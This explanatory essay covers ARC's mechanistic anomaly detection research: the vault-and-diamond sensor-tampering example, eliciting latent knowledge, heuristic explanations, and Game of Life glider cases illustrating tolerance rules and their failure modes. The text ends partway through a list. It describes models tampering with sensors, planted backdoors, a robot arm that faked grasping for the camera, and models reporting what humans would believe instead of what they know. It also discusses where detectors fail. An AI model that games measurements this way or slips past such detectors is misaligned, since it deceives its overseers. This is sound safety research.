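# What it means for a model's output to arise "for the same reason" as on trusted data

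## A diamond in a vault: asking why a prediction comes out as it does

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a branch of AI safety research on detecting when an AI model produces a familiar kind of output in an unfamiliar way. People come to trust a model on a large set of inputs after seeing it do well on them. When its output on a new input looks just as good, they want to know whether the same computation produced it. In this literature, a mechanism is a part or pattern of the model's computation that can produce a given output. A mechanistic anomaly is an output produced by a mechanism other than those that produce such outputs on the trusted data. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu developed the idea in 2022 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. The approach depends on what it means for two outputs to arise "for the same reason",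 and nobody yet has a complete formal answer to that.

Ordinary anomaly detection is older and simpler. Xu explained the contrast in a 2023 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, using the example of a factory that makes widgets. The owners can't define a bad widget, but they know that the average one is good, so they measure each one in a few ways and discard any that is several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. This method needs measurements that track what the owners care about, and with AI models those can be missing. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, recalls that OpenAI once tried to train a robot arm to grasp a yellow ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to grasp the ball. A second camera at another angle would have caught this, but Neyman worries that a sufficiently advanced model could learn to exploit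 any remaining gaps in the measurements.

### What the cameras leave out

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano wrote in November 2022, begins with someone who keeps a diamond in a vault with several cameras on it, and who has a model that predicts extremely well what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner uses the model to plan. He gives it the state of the vault and a candidate set of actions, looks at the predicted footage, repeats this for other candidates, and carries out a plan whose footage shows the diamond in its place. But some plans lead to a future in which the diamond is gone and somebody has tampered with the cameras, and the predicted footage for those plans looks the same. Researchers call this sensor tampering, which means making measurements look good without making the measured thing good. Xu told Filan that the diamond is always a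 metaphor for a human being who is happy, healthy and alive.

A model that correctly predicts the footage from a tampered camera presumably contains information about the tampering, since the footage depends on it, but its output leaves that information out. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), named in the report of the same title by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), is the problem of training a model to report what it represents about events that the cameras do not show. "Latent" here means hidden from the people who ask. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

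Developers could train the model to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" and mark its answers on cases where people know the truth. The model could then get full marks in two ways. It could report what it represents, or it could work out what a person looking at the evidence would conclude and give that as its answer. Both give the same answers on every case that people can check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's environment as a causal diagram in which the developers observe only some variables, so their feedback can depend only on those. It proves that no training strategy that relies on feedback and looks only at the model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. Such a strategy could still produce one by luck. The theorem does not rule out methods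 that also examine the model's computation, such as mechanistic anomaly detection, though it gives no assurance that they will work.

### Explaining the pattern by training or by mechanism

It is odd for a computation to keep producing footage of an undisturbed diamond. The footage consists of millions of pixels, yet the views from different angles fit together as views of one object, which keeps its place and shape from frame to frame. Xu told Filan that random pixels would never show a diamond, so the fact that one often appears "demands explanation".

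One explanation is that training made the model match reality, and in reality a diamond in a vault mostly stays where it is. ARC calls this the teleological explanation because it appeals to what the training was for. A mechanistic explanation leaves out the model's history. It explains, from the weights (the numbers that training has set) and the inputs, why this particular computation produces this very specific pattern.

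Only the mechanistic kind of explanation helps against tampering. Training pushed the model to predict whatever the cameras show, and a tampered camera still shows a diamond. "It learned to match the cameras" therefore explains the prediction equally well with or without tampering, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart. Leaving out the training history also loses nothing, because the weights and the input determine the output, however the weights were produced. ARC describes this by saying that the weights "screen off" the training process.

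Two models can make the same prediction through different mechanisms. A very simple model might keep a list of objects, including a diamond, and use rules to carry their properties from one moment to the next. A more complex model might simulate physics in detail and have no entry for "diamond". Its prediction that the diamond persists would follow only indirectly from light reflecting off stable patterns of atoms.

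ARC hopes for a heuristic explanation of why, in the physics simulator, a diamond present at one moment is likely to be present at the next. A heuristic explanation is an argument from the model's weights and inputs for why a behaviour occurs. It is weaker than a proof, which ARC does not expect anyone to find here, and new considerations can overturn it. In the comments on the forum copy of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2022) ruled out any explanation that merely asserts that the predictor works. The explanation has to trace which activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes) go together, in what ways, and why that leads to predictions like a human's.

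### The question in symbols

ARC's general form of the problem has three ingredients. The first is a function f that takes an input and returns a real number. It bundles the model together with some property of the model's output, for instance whether the predicted footage shows the diamond safe. Then there is the trusted data D, a set of inputs on which people are confident that the model's good-looking outputs are good. Across D the value of f varies around its average, E[f]. Finally there is a new input from outside the trusted data, x*. What people want to know is how much of the difference

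f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation of f on D, and how much comes from new ones.

As a hypothetical example, let f be 1 when the predicted footage shows the diamond throughout and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the diamond stays in four fifths of the trusted cases, and that in the rest a thief steals it and the cameras show an empty stand. Then E[f] is 0.8, and f varies on D only with whether the diamond stays. Now take a new input x* with f(x*) = 1, which is 0.2 above the average. If the diamond stays on x*, the usual reason explains all of that 0.2. If the diamond is gone, the usual reason would make f 0, which is 0.8 below the average, so something else must have raised f by 1.

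In Neyman's version of the set-up, a model M does exactly what people want on the trusted data D and then earns a high reward on an input x*. The plan is to find features of M's activations that explain why it does so well on D, and to predict the reward on x* from those features alone. Running M on x* gives the actual reward, and comparing it with the prediction shows whether the features that explain the trusted behaviour also account for the reward on x* or something new was at work.

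More recent work keeps this framing but defines a reason differently. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use a trained network and a small trusted set to test how far any trusted sample can explain the output on a test input. They make many small changes to the network's weights and record how the error on each sample changes. If the error on the test input rises and falls together with the error on trusted samples, the outputs presumably depend on the same mechanism. Nobody has to write down an explanation, so the method is practical for networks that people cannot reverse-engineer. However, it treats "the same reason" as "sensitivity to the same weights", and these may not always coincide. Two mechanisms could share many weights and still differ in the respect that matters.

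### Why an unusual input is a different matter

This differs from checking whether x* looks strange. ARC says explicitly that f may behave anomalously on innocuous inputs and normally on outliers. Xu illustrates normal behavior on an outlier with a model that has learned to add. If the model uses the algorithm it learned in training to add two numbers larger than any in its training data, there is no mechanistic anomaly, however large they are.

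For the reverse case, Keenan and colleagues use an image classifier with a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker has planted. The network labels some pictures "airplane" because they contain the features of an airplane, and others because they contain a small checkerboard pattern. Christiano lists several less artificial examples from language models. A model may write a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong, either because the model does not know the answer or because it represents the character as not knowing it, and a reader could not tell which from the story.

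A natural compromise would be to look for outliers among the model's activations instead of its inputs. Neyman gives two reasons why this falls short. A naive version treats every direction in activation space as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour far more than others. It also works well only if being anomalous is a linear function of the activations, which we have no reason to assume. For example, he suggests that the product of three activations might matter. Suppose that three activations each take the value +1 or −1, and that on the trusted data their product is always +1, with the four possible combinations equally common. Each activation is then positive half the time, and no two of them are correlated. On the new input all three are −1. Each value and each pair of values has occurred before, and the point is exactly as far from the average as all the trusted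 points are. An outlier test based on averages and correlations would therefore miss this input, even though its product is −1, which never occurs in the trusted data.

### The two-step test

Christiano's 2022 proposal for the vault has two steps. The first is to find the normal reason why, on data without sensor tampering, the predicted footage looks as though the diamond stayed. This reason is the reference explanation, written π. The second step is to test, when the model again predicts a safe-looking diamond on a new input, whether π still applies or something different is happening.

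The meaning of "applies" is clearest when the explanation cites definite events. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, a companion piece about a much simpler world than a vault, treats an explanation as a claim that certain things often happen and lead to the behaviour. We can test the explanation on one instance by checking whether those things happened there. If they did, and were enough to produce the output, the explanation accounts for it. If they did not, the output was a coincidence or had some other cause.

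Charlie Steiner, commenting on the proposal, suspected a regress. If it takes a second AI to judge whether the first is reasoning in the usual way, a third may have to judge the second. Christiano answered that there is not supposed to be a second AI. The search for an explanation, and for parts of it that fail on the new input, is in NP, the class of problems where checking a proposed solution is easy even if finding one is hard, so people would not need to trust whatever did the searching. I think this deals with the regress fairly well, provided that someone first makes the check precise, but it does not make the search itself feasible. ARC acknowledges in its post that there is a good chance finding explanations will prove impossible.

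The proposal also still lacks precise definitions of "explanation" and "applies", except within some simple schemes of argument, though the function, the trusted data and the new input are well defined. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account of the agenda by an ARC researcher, says that nobody has managed to turn the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has mostly set this work aside while it studies why models perform well in the first place. So for now, we can only judge informally what the two steps do in particular cases.

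### Four thefts

Take the predictor that simulates physics. Spelled out a little, its reference explanation for the steady image of a diamond runs like this:

- The diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms. The forces that hold it together are strong enough for it to survive small disturbances, and small disturbances are all that it meets.
- Since the arrangement does not change, light reflects from it in the same way from one frame to the next.
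- The cameras capture that light, and because they all face the same object, their pictures agree.

π describes how the prediction arises from atoms and light in the model's simulation, so a theft can stop π from applying only if the simulation includes the theft. If it doesn't, and the model predicts a diamond where the real cameras will show an empty stand, the prediction is simply wrong. Christiano worries less about those cases, since people can train the model on the new data to correct the error.

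In the first theft, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image does not change. Light still reflects from an object in the vault and the cameras still record it faithfully, so anyone who inspected only the cameras would find them in order. But the arrangement of atoms is not stable, since the later frame has different atoms in a different pattern. The image stayed the same because the robber had noted how the diamond looked and built a fake that reflects light in nearly the same way, and the explanation π does not include a robber.

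An atom-perfect replica is harder to rule out. It matches the original down to the position of each atom, so comparing the arrangement before and after the theft would show no difference. The arrangement did stay the same, but π's explanation for this is false. According to π, the atoms stay put because they sit in a deep potential well, so only a large push could dislodge them, and no large push comes. But the theft involved a giant disturbance, and the arrangement survived only because somebody engineered that outcome. The replica therefore fails the test, but only because π includes the claim that all disturbances were small. If π had started from the bare fact that the arrangement is constant, the replica would have passed. The two-step test doesn't specify how far back π should go.

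One can also question whether the replica should count as a theft, since a jeweller might not mind it. *Finding gliders in the game of life* discusses the same case with a strawberry. A strawberry's redness, seeds and flavour normally go together because of where strawberries come from. In an atomic replica they go together because of a copying machine, which could have copied some of the atoms and not others, so the replica does not count as a strawberry. The post explains that this first looked like a bug but later seemed right, because someone who asks an AI to move them from one place to another does not want it to kill them and put a perfect copy at the destination. That example is hard to dispute, but by the same reasoning ARC also excludes a berry from a plant that people have grown from a synthesised copy of a strawberry's genome, which most people would probably call a strawberry.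 A definition by normal reasons sometimes takes into account more of a thing's causal history than people would want.

When the robber tampers with the cameras, the part of π that links the object in the vault to the pictures fails, because the pictures no longer come from light the object reflected. Even if the diamond sat there untouched, π would not account for the doctored camera's footage. This seems the right result, because such footage would not be evidence about the diamond either way.

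The remaining possibility is coincidence, which requires no trickery. Suppose the diamond is gone and electrical noise in each camera happens to produce an image of a diamond, positioned so that the views are consistent. The step of the explanation that derives the cameras' agreement from a single object in front of them then fails, because each image has a separate cause. ARC suggests a small version of this for experiments. A program turns a string of 10,000 bits into an image of 256 by 256 pixels by drawing lines, circles and squares, and a detector is trained to fire when there is a square near the middle. It usually fires because the bits specified a square there, but occasionally it fires because four unrelated lines landed in about the right places. In a vault, chance alone would practically never produce such a coincidence. But an owner who searches a huge number of plans for ones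 with good-looking footage may find a plan that makes the noise fall the right way, and Xu, talking to Filan, named actions that manipulate sensor noise as one of the things the method has to catch.

### When the explanation covers too much

Christiano draws a bolder suggestion from such cases. He thinks it may be impossible to steal the diamond and have it remain on camera for the normal reason, and that if a robber's action left the normal reason in force, one could plausibly define it as not stealing. (A guard who saves the diamond by a method never seen in the trusted data is a separate difficulty.) Ramana Kumar objected in the comments that this makes the approach unfalsifiable. He argued that a counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation for safe-looking footage still applies, but if the predictor knows that, the usual explanation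 does not apply. Christiano disagreed, replying that one can look for cases in which a model intuitively distinguishes two mechanisms although no heuristic argument separates them, and that once the tools exist, one can try them on backdoors and real instances of tampering. This answers the objection in principle, but the first kind of search is hard to carry out while "heuristic argument" has no settled definition, as Christiano more or less concedes.

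Kumar's other objection is that π, the explanation used in the test, concerns the circuits of a particular network, while the explanation people care about concerns the world, namely that there was a diamond in the vault and the cameras were working. Both explanations hold on the trusted data. But the part of π that looks like object permanence might be only a group of circuits that does something similar on those inputs, or π might involve an alien concept of a diamond that people would reject if they understood it. π could then still account for the prediction on new inputs where the diamond is gone. Christiano doubted that this could happen and asked for a worked example showing what happens in the vault and what sort of circuit would naturally cover both the ordinary persistence of the diamond and the trick. Vikrant Varma sketched two possibilities, including a robber who exploits a notion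 of object permanence that humans do not share, but nobody in the thread supplied the circuits.

The proposal does not rest on that doubt, however. There is a simpler way for π to cover bad cases. Tampering may have some small probability even on data where it never occurred, so a thorough explanation of why diamonds appear on camera would include tampering as a possible cause. The whole of π would then account for a tampered prediction too. Christiano's reply is to test the parts of π as well as the whole. A part, or sub-explanation, keeps some of the mechanisms in π and omits others, and it qualifies for the test if it still explains the trusted behaviour to within a small tolerance. A part that omits only tampering explains the footage on D almost as well as the whole does, but it cannot account for the diamond on a doctored camera. One such failure is enough to flag the input.

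## Gliders in the Game of Life: when a behaviour has several reasons

Testing parts of an explanation only helps if someone can identify the parts and say how much each explains. The vault example is too complicated for that. ARC's companion piece applies the idea to the Game of Life, where the physics is a few rules on a grid and the numbers fit on a page.

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It runs without players on an infinite grid of square cells, each alive or dead, which all change together in steps. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A random starting grid usually settles into scattered debris, much of it stable, which enthusiasts call ash. Some patterns move. The best known is the glider, a group of five live cells that changes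 shape at each step and returns to its first shape after four steps, one cell further right and one cell further down.

### A pattern that chance does not explain

ARC imagines scientists who cannot see the grid and do not know the rules. They have two sensors, A and B, and each fires on any step when the cell under it is alive. B lies 25 cells from A along the diagonal, so a glider that passes A reaches B 100 steps later. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the two were independent, A would fire and B would follow exactly 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps (0.1% of 0.1%). This "A-B pattern" actually occurs on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that some object, which they call a glider, travels from A to B, but they don't know what it consists of.

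They then train a model to generate sensor readings like those they recorded. ARC supposes that the trained model works by simulating the game. The model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, runs it for 1,000 steps and outputs what happened at A and B. It reproduces the A-B pattern at the same surprising rate as in the recorded readings, so something in its computation must correspond to the travelling object. The scientists are now in the same position as the diamond's owner, with sensor readings instead of footage and a glider instead of the diamond.

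The crudest heuristic explanation treats all cells as independent. Each cell starts with a 10% chance of being alive. Applying the rules to a cell and its eight neighbours gives a chance of about 5% after one step, which is correct because the cells are independent at the start. Repeating the calculation with 5% gives about 0.75% after two steps, which is too low because neighbouring cells depend on many of the same cells from the step before and so tend to be alive together. Within a few steps the estimated density falls to almost nothing, whereas a real grid levels off at the density of its ash.

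Those errors would matter to someone who wanted to know the density. The argument has a more basic problem with the A-B pattern. If all cells are independent, then so are the two sensors, and we can only multiply their rates, which explains none of the hundredfold excess.

ARC improves the argument by adding a sequence of events. The random starting grid has about a 0.004% chance of containing a glider at any given cell, because five given cells are all alive with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and a glider can start in any of four shapes. According to the crude argument, most other cells soon die, so the glider's path is probably clear. If the glider starts on the correct diagonal and meets nothing, applying the rules shows that it sets off A and then, 100 steps later, B.

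This gives an A-B pattern on about 0.004% of steps, forty times the chance rate and two fifths of the observed rate. The estimate leaves out gliders that form later from debris and underestimates how much ash lies in the way. ARC admits that the estimate is still not very good, but a more careful argument could add what is missing.

### Checking a single run

The explanation is now that a glider often appears with nothing in its way, which produces an A-B pattern. This accounts for the pattern on a new run if the model's simulation shows that a glider appeared and nothing blocked it, because the rules of the game then guarantee the pattern. In this example, the scientists could read the explanation and work out what a glider is. ARC wants a check that doesn't require anyone to understand the explanation, since nobody can count on doing so for a model with trillions of parameters.

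The check distinguishes between runs that produce identical sensor readings. Suppose one glider passes A and an unrelated one passes B 100 steps later. Both sensors fire with the right delay, but no glider travelled from A to B, so the explanation does not account for the pattern. The same is true if a glider passes A and crashes, and the wreckage immediately produces a new glider that heads towards B.

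The explanation also requires the glider to be in the starting grid, so a glider that forms out of debris on step 40 fails the check. So does one that comes from a glider gun, a pattern that keeps emitting gliders. ARC regards the glider gun case as a serious problem. The corresponding case in the vault example is a guard using an unfamiliar defence.

This is easy because the explanation consists of a few events that either happen or don't. Heuristic explanations can also cite averages and correlations, and it is less clear what it would mean for a correlation to "happen" on one run. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists the check as one of three major challenges for the whole approach. ARC was fairly hopeful about this one and expected significant progress within six months, but there is still no general definition.

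### How much an explanation may leave out

A more careful explanation would include several ways for the pattern to arise. This is normal. Christiano, Neyman and Xu point out in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) that a claim of the form "A or B" will often have two sufficient explanations, neither of them wrong. For the A-B pattern, ARC lists three possibilities:

- A glider travels from A to B, on 0.004% of steps.
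- A and B both fire by coincidence, on 0.0001% of steps.
- An acorn, another small pattern, appears between the sensors, expands without meeting debris and sets off both of them, on 0.000001% of steps.

ARC is not sure that an acorn can do this, but it serves as an example of a rare mechanism. If the scientists use the whole list as their reference explanation π, then π accounts for acorns as well as gliders, and they cannot pick out the gliders. Tampering raised the same problem in the vault. It could do so here too if the sensors were themselves patterns in the grid, because a machine in the grid could then fool them by imitating a glider.

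ARC deals with this first in the simplest possible setting. Suppose that a behaviour can come about in N ways that never overlap, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N on the trusted data. Choose a small tolerance ε. A set S of these reasons is an admissible sub-explanation (ARC's phrase is "plausibly good") if

∑ₖ∈S pₖ ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N).

An admissible sub-explanation leaves at most a fraction ε of the trusted behaviour unexplained. The rule flags a new output if at least one admissible sub-explanation fails to explain it. When several reasons contribute to the same output, ARC uses a graded version: it calculates the fraction of the output that each admissible sub-explanation explains and takes the smallest.

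Whoever applies the rule should choose ε to be larger than the share of the trusted behaviour that bad reasons, such as tampering, could account for. They do not have to know which reasons are bad. As long as the bad reasons together account for no more than ε of the trusted behaviour, the set of all the good reasons is admissible. This set cannot account for an output that comes from a bad reason, so the rule flags that output.

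In this setting, the rule flags an output that has a single reason exactly when that reason accounts for at most ε of the trusted behaviour, since only then can a sub-explanation omit it. As Xu described in his interview with Filan (2023), ignoring some mechanism may lose a thousandth of the explanation on average during training, but all of it on the case at hand. This difference suggests that the case at hand came about in another way.

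The three rates above add up to 0.004101%, of which gliders make up 97.5%, coincidences 2.4% and acorns about 0.02%. With ε at 0.1%, the rule flags acorns, as it should. It doesn't flag coincidences, which is slightly awkward, because a sub-explanation without them explains only 97.6% of the patterns, well short of the required 99.9%.

ARC avoids this by having the scientists instead explain why A-B patterns are so much more common than they would be by chance. Coincidences don't contribute to that excess, so a sub-explanation can leave them out and still account for all of it. Further observations narrow down the explanation. For example, the pattern may be more common when the area around the sensors is quiet, as expected if the pattern comes from an object that debris can stop.

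Suppose gliders explain 99.99% of the excess and acorns the remaining 0.01%. With ε at 0.1%, an admissible sub-explanation has to explain at least 99.9%, so "gliders only" is admissible. It does not account for a pattern that an acorn produced, so the rule flags that pattern. Acorns alone explain too little, so every admissible sub-explanation includes gliders. The rule therefore passes a pattern that a glider produced, without anyone having to label either mechanism.

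ARC itself says that real explanations are not lists of separate reasons. Xu told Filan that he doubts anyone will be able to point to a program and count "seven distinct mechanisms" in it. He expects a layered mess in which one thing splits into two and then interacts with a third.

Some contributions may also be negative. *MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes on mechanistic anomaly detection, describes a problem Redwood Research had with its method for testing explanations. If an explanation leaves out both a part of the network that promotes a behaviour and a part that inhibits it, the two omissions can cancel, making the explanation look complete.

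Suppose three mechanisms contribute 100, 10 and −10 to the frequency of some behaviour. A sub-explanation that leaves out the last two still gives the correct total of 100, so it is admissible at any tolerance. The rule would then flag every output of the second mechanism, even though that mechanism contributes a tenth as much as the first. If the second and third mechanisms act on different inputs, one could detect the omission by comparing the sub-explanation with the behaviour on each input instead of only comparing totals.

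### A thousand kinds of glider

So far gliders have counted as one reason. Suppose π instead divides them into 1,000 equally common kinds, for example by their starting shape and position on the diagonal. Each kind then explains 0.09999% of the excess. A sub-explanation that leaves out one kind still explains 99.90001%, which is just enough. Since this is true of each kind, the rule flags every glider. The only change is in the explanation's granularity, meaning how finely it divides its mechanisms.

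| Reason for the A-B pattern | Share it explains | Share left without it | With ε = 0.1% | With ε = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gliders, counted as one reason | 99.99% | 0.01% | pass | pass |
| Acorns | 0.01% | 99.99% | flag | flag |
| One of 1,000 kinds of glider | 0.09999% | 99.90001% | flag | pass |
| One of 10,000 kinds of glider | 0.009999% | 99.990001% | flag | flag |

In ARC's more extreme example for the vault, ε is one in a billion and the steady image of the diamond depends on a billion equally important factors, "perhaps a billion different types of object permanence". On a new input, the diamond appears safe because of object permanence type 79927168. The rule cannot distinguish this from tampering, because both are rare enough to omit. ARC describes false alarms on ordinary inputs as mild and very manageable, but in this example the rule would flag every input, so its usefulness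 depends heavily on the two remedies that ARC offers.

The first is to make ε smaller. With 1,000 kinds of glider this works, as the last column of the table shows. In general, a tolerance that catches everything bad and passes everything good exists only if the bad reasons together are rarer than the rarest good one. With 10,000 kinds of glider, each kind is slightly rarer than acorns, so no value of ε works.

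Using a smaller ε also requires evidence that the bad reasons are rare enough. Xu's rule of thumb is that if a million samples contain no bad behaviour, its rate cannot be much more than one in a million. By the same reasoning, a tolerance of one in a billion would require about a billion clean samples. The alternative is some independent assurance, such as knowing that nobody could have tampered with the data when it was collected.

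ARC's other remedy is to ask the AI for a distribution over plans in which the reasons the diamond appears safe occur in roughly their normal proportions. ARC does not elaborate, but presumably the owner would then judge the plans together. If all billion kinds of object permanence appear in their usual proportions, a sub-explanation that omits one of them misses about a billionth of the successes. If one plan in ten tampers with the cameras, a sub-explanation that omits tampering misses a tenth, which is easy to notice. This could work for an owner willing to pick a plan at random from the batch, but it offers little to someone who has searched for the single best plan and wants to know whether that one is safe.

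For new inputs from the same distribution as the trusted data, Xu suggested to Filan the more direct approach of putting every mechanism that occurred in training on a white list and flagging everything else. He argued that with a million samples, the false alarm rate should be about one in a million, because anything more common would have shown up already. That bound is fair for a single mechanism, but the total false alarm rate again depends on how finely mechanisms are divided. A million samples can contain at most a million of the billion kinds of object permanence, so at least 99.9% of later inputs would involve a kind that is not on the list. If there are only a thousand kinds, a million samples will almost certainly include them all. The white list also lacks the tolerance rule's protection against imperfect data, since a single tampered sample would put tampering on the list.

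Keenan and colleagues make a similar tradeoff in their version for image classifiers. They average how strongly the test input is coupled to the trusted samples of each class, and keep only the highest average. An output needs to match only one class, however small a part of the trusted set that class is, so it isn't flagged just for being rare. But then every class in the trusted set has to be clean. For other kinds of model, their default is to average over all the trusted samples, so how common a mechanism is matters again.

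A better solution would be a principle for deciding which kinds belong together, and one of ARC's cases hints at one. A glider travelling from A to B hits a piece of debris and starts to fall apart, then hits a second piece that happens to restore it. ARC expects the rule to flag this because any particular crash of this sort is rare, but allows an exception if there is a systematic reason why many different crashes leave a glider intact and on time. This suggests that kinds count as one reason when one argument covers them all. The 1,000 kinds of glider would then be a single reason, because the same four-step cycle carries each of them from A to B.

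This seems right for gliders, but it is not yet a definition. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that without a precise definition of "distinct mechanisms", people may gerrymander the categories to avoid a counterexample.

### Splitting on an irrelevant fact

Even with gliders as a single reason, one can make the rule flag everything by adding a condition to the argument. Take a new run on which an ordinary glider goes from A to B. About a tenth of the starting cells are alive, so it is easy to find four live ones far away from both sensors. Let X be the fact that these four cells are all alive at the start. X is true of the new run, but on a random starting grid its probability is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. Now split the argument about gliders in two:

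- Sometimes X is true, and a glider appears and travels from A to B.
- Sometimes X is false, and a glider appears and travels from A to B.

The second half explains 99.99% of what the whole argument explained, so with ε at 0.1% it is an admissible sub-explanation for gliders. Leaving out acorns as well still explains about 99.98%, which is enough. But the second half covers only runs where X is false, so it does not explain the new run, and the rule flags an ordinary glider. Every other run also has four live cells somewhere that could be used to define X, so the rule flags every run. A smaller ε does not help, because each cell added to X makes X ten times rarer.

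This is special-casing. It does more damage than dividing gliders too finely because whoever is searching can choose X after seeing the new input, and X need not have anything to do with how the model works. It also breaks no rule of logic. A valid proof that something is common can show that X is usually false and that the thing happens whenever X is false, even if the second part never uses the falsity of X. ARC says that choosing a sub-explanation should be like picking terms out of a sum, not like training a classifier that can arbitrarily label any case good or bad.

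Selection can bias heuristic arguments in another way. An appendix to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* gives the example of a sum of many terms, each +1 or −1, with no known reason for either sign to be more common. The natural first estimate is zero. Someone who computes individual terms but reports only the positive ones can push the estimate far above the true value, even though every reported term is correct. Proofs do not have this weakness. Any rule that allows a search over all heuristic arguments therefore has to limit which arguments the search may pick.

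### Three ways to rule out special-casing

ARC originally hoped to use only the simplest argument that explains most of the trusted behaviour. This works well for the four cells, because "gliders travel from A to B unless these four cells are alive" is longer than "gliders travel from A to B" and explains slightly less. The simplest argument therefore leaves out the cells, and it would probably leave out acorns too.

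To apply this, one needs a measure of simplicity. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* sketches one for the quality of an explanation π of a phenomenon φ:

log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|.

Here Ẽ(φ, π) is the estimated probability of φ in light of π, and |π| is the length of π. If φ is the occurrence of an A-B pattern at a given step, and we ignore coincidences for simplicity, leaving out acorns lowers the estimate from 0.004001% to 0.004%, a loss of less than a thousandth of a bit. Describing an acorn takes many bits, so the explanation is better without it.

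The measure also penalises needless detail. The extreme case is explaining a behaviour by checking every possible input. Christiano, Neyman and Xu accept this as an explanation but a bad one, because it replaces one mystery with as many coincidences as there are inputs. They also say the exact formula seems unreasonable, since length is only a rough guide to how surprising an explanation is. *MAD Agenda* likewise uses a complexity penalty to keep an explanation to one mechanism, and leaves open how to weigh simplicity against accuracy.

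The simplest argument may be too broad. In a different model, "something crosses from A to B" might be shorter to state than any description of a glider, and it could also cover a machine that imitates one. ARC thinks that choosing the simplest argument works better than other ways of favouring honest answers by penalising complicated ones, but that it does not always work. ARC therefore turned to the rule that any admissible sub-explanation may raise an alarm.

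That rule is stricter. If the simplest argument is admissible and fails to account for an output, the rule flags that output too, and it may flag many more. Its results are also easy to check, whereas it is hard to show that a given argument is the simplest. However, the rule raises more false alarms, and if arguments can use special-casing, it flags every output.

ARC therefore hopes to keep the stricter rule and block special-casing by restricting the arguments. One idea is to let an argument cover cases that violate an assumption it never uses. The second half of the split argument assumes that the four cells are not all alive, but the steps that take the glider from A to B don't use this assumption. The same steps work when the cells are all alive, so the argument should count as accounting for the new run.

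This is convincing for distant cells. In the Game of Life an effect spreads by at most one cell per step, so during a run of 1,000 steps a cell more than 1,000 cells away from a sensor cannot affect it. Closer cells are harder to deal with. Suppose the four live cells lie near the glider's path and could have produced debris in its way, but on this run did not. An argument could use the assumption that they are not all alive to show that a clear path is slightly more likely. Because that assumption is false on the new run, the argument would not cover it, and the result would be a false alarm about a glider that met no obstacle. ARC would need a way to discount assumptions that an argument uses but could easily do without, and it does not propose one.

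Another idea is to find a single explanation π first and allow only its parts as sub-explanations. If π is that gliders appear and travel from A to B, with no reference to the four cells, then "gliders, when these cells are not all alive" is not a part of π. ARC uses this form of the rule in its proposal for the vault. It is the most convincing of the three answers because it prevents anyone from adding a special case after seeing the new input.

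But this makes the result depend heavily on how π is written. If π has a single step in which "something" crosses from A to B, no part of it covers gliders without also covering acorns, so acorns pass. If π lists 10,000 kinds of glider, the false alarms return. If a trained network happens to treat the four cells as a special case, a π for that network might even include them, and including them would arguably be correct. ARC counts finding sufficiently specific explanations as the main technical risk in its plan, and says there is "no simple intuitive story" for why it should be feasible.

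## Two cameras and one hidden cause: turning an explanation into arithmetic

A trained network's behaviour usually depends on averages and correlations among thousands of activations, rather than on a short list of events like the one for gliders. To apply the tolerance rule, we need to know how much of that behaviour each part of π explains, which requires a way to turn an argument into a number. Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed a framework for this in 2022 but left the central algorithm as an open problem.

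### Unrelated until an argument relates them

Suppose we know the average of X and the average of Y and want the average of their product. If we know nothing about how X and Y are related, we have no reason to expect a positive correlation or a negative one, and the natural guess is

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y].

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* takes its title from this default. We treat two quantities as independent until we find an argument that they are related, and then we revise the estimate, as we did for the two sensors after the argument about gliders.

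The paper's main example comes from prime numbers. A random number below N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If x being prime did not affect the chance that x + 2 is prime, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs below N in which both are prime. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, which is badly wrong because one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. For x and x + 2, the estimate is too low because if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Allowing for this and for divisibility by other primes raises the estimate by about 30%.

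Every step here is ordinary deduction except the assumption that things are unrelated unless an argument relates them. These steps therefore give a reason for the estimate, which counting the actual pairs up to a million would not do.

### From arguments to estimates

A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that takes a formal expression for a quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate of Y based on those arguments. ARC's later papers write this as G(Y | Π), with G for "guesser". Like a proof checker, an estimator doesn't look for arguments itself, so its estimate is only as good as the arguments it is given. But it always returns a number, even with no arguments, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a complete proof.

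*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. With no arguments, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so it averages 4.5 and the estimate is 90. A proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, which is exact. The first proof was valid but moved the estimate slightly away from the truth. This can happen to any estimator, because an argument about one part of a sum can't show that the other parts happen to deviate in the opposite direction.

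The 2022 paper lists six conditions that a good estimator should meet:

- It estimates a constant as that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
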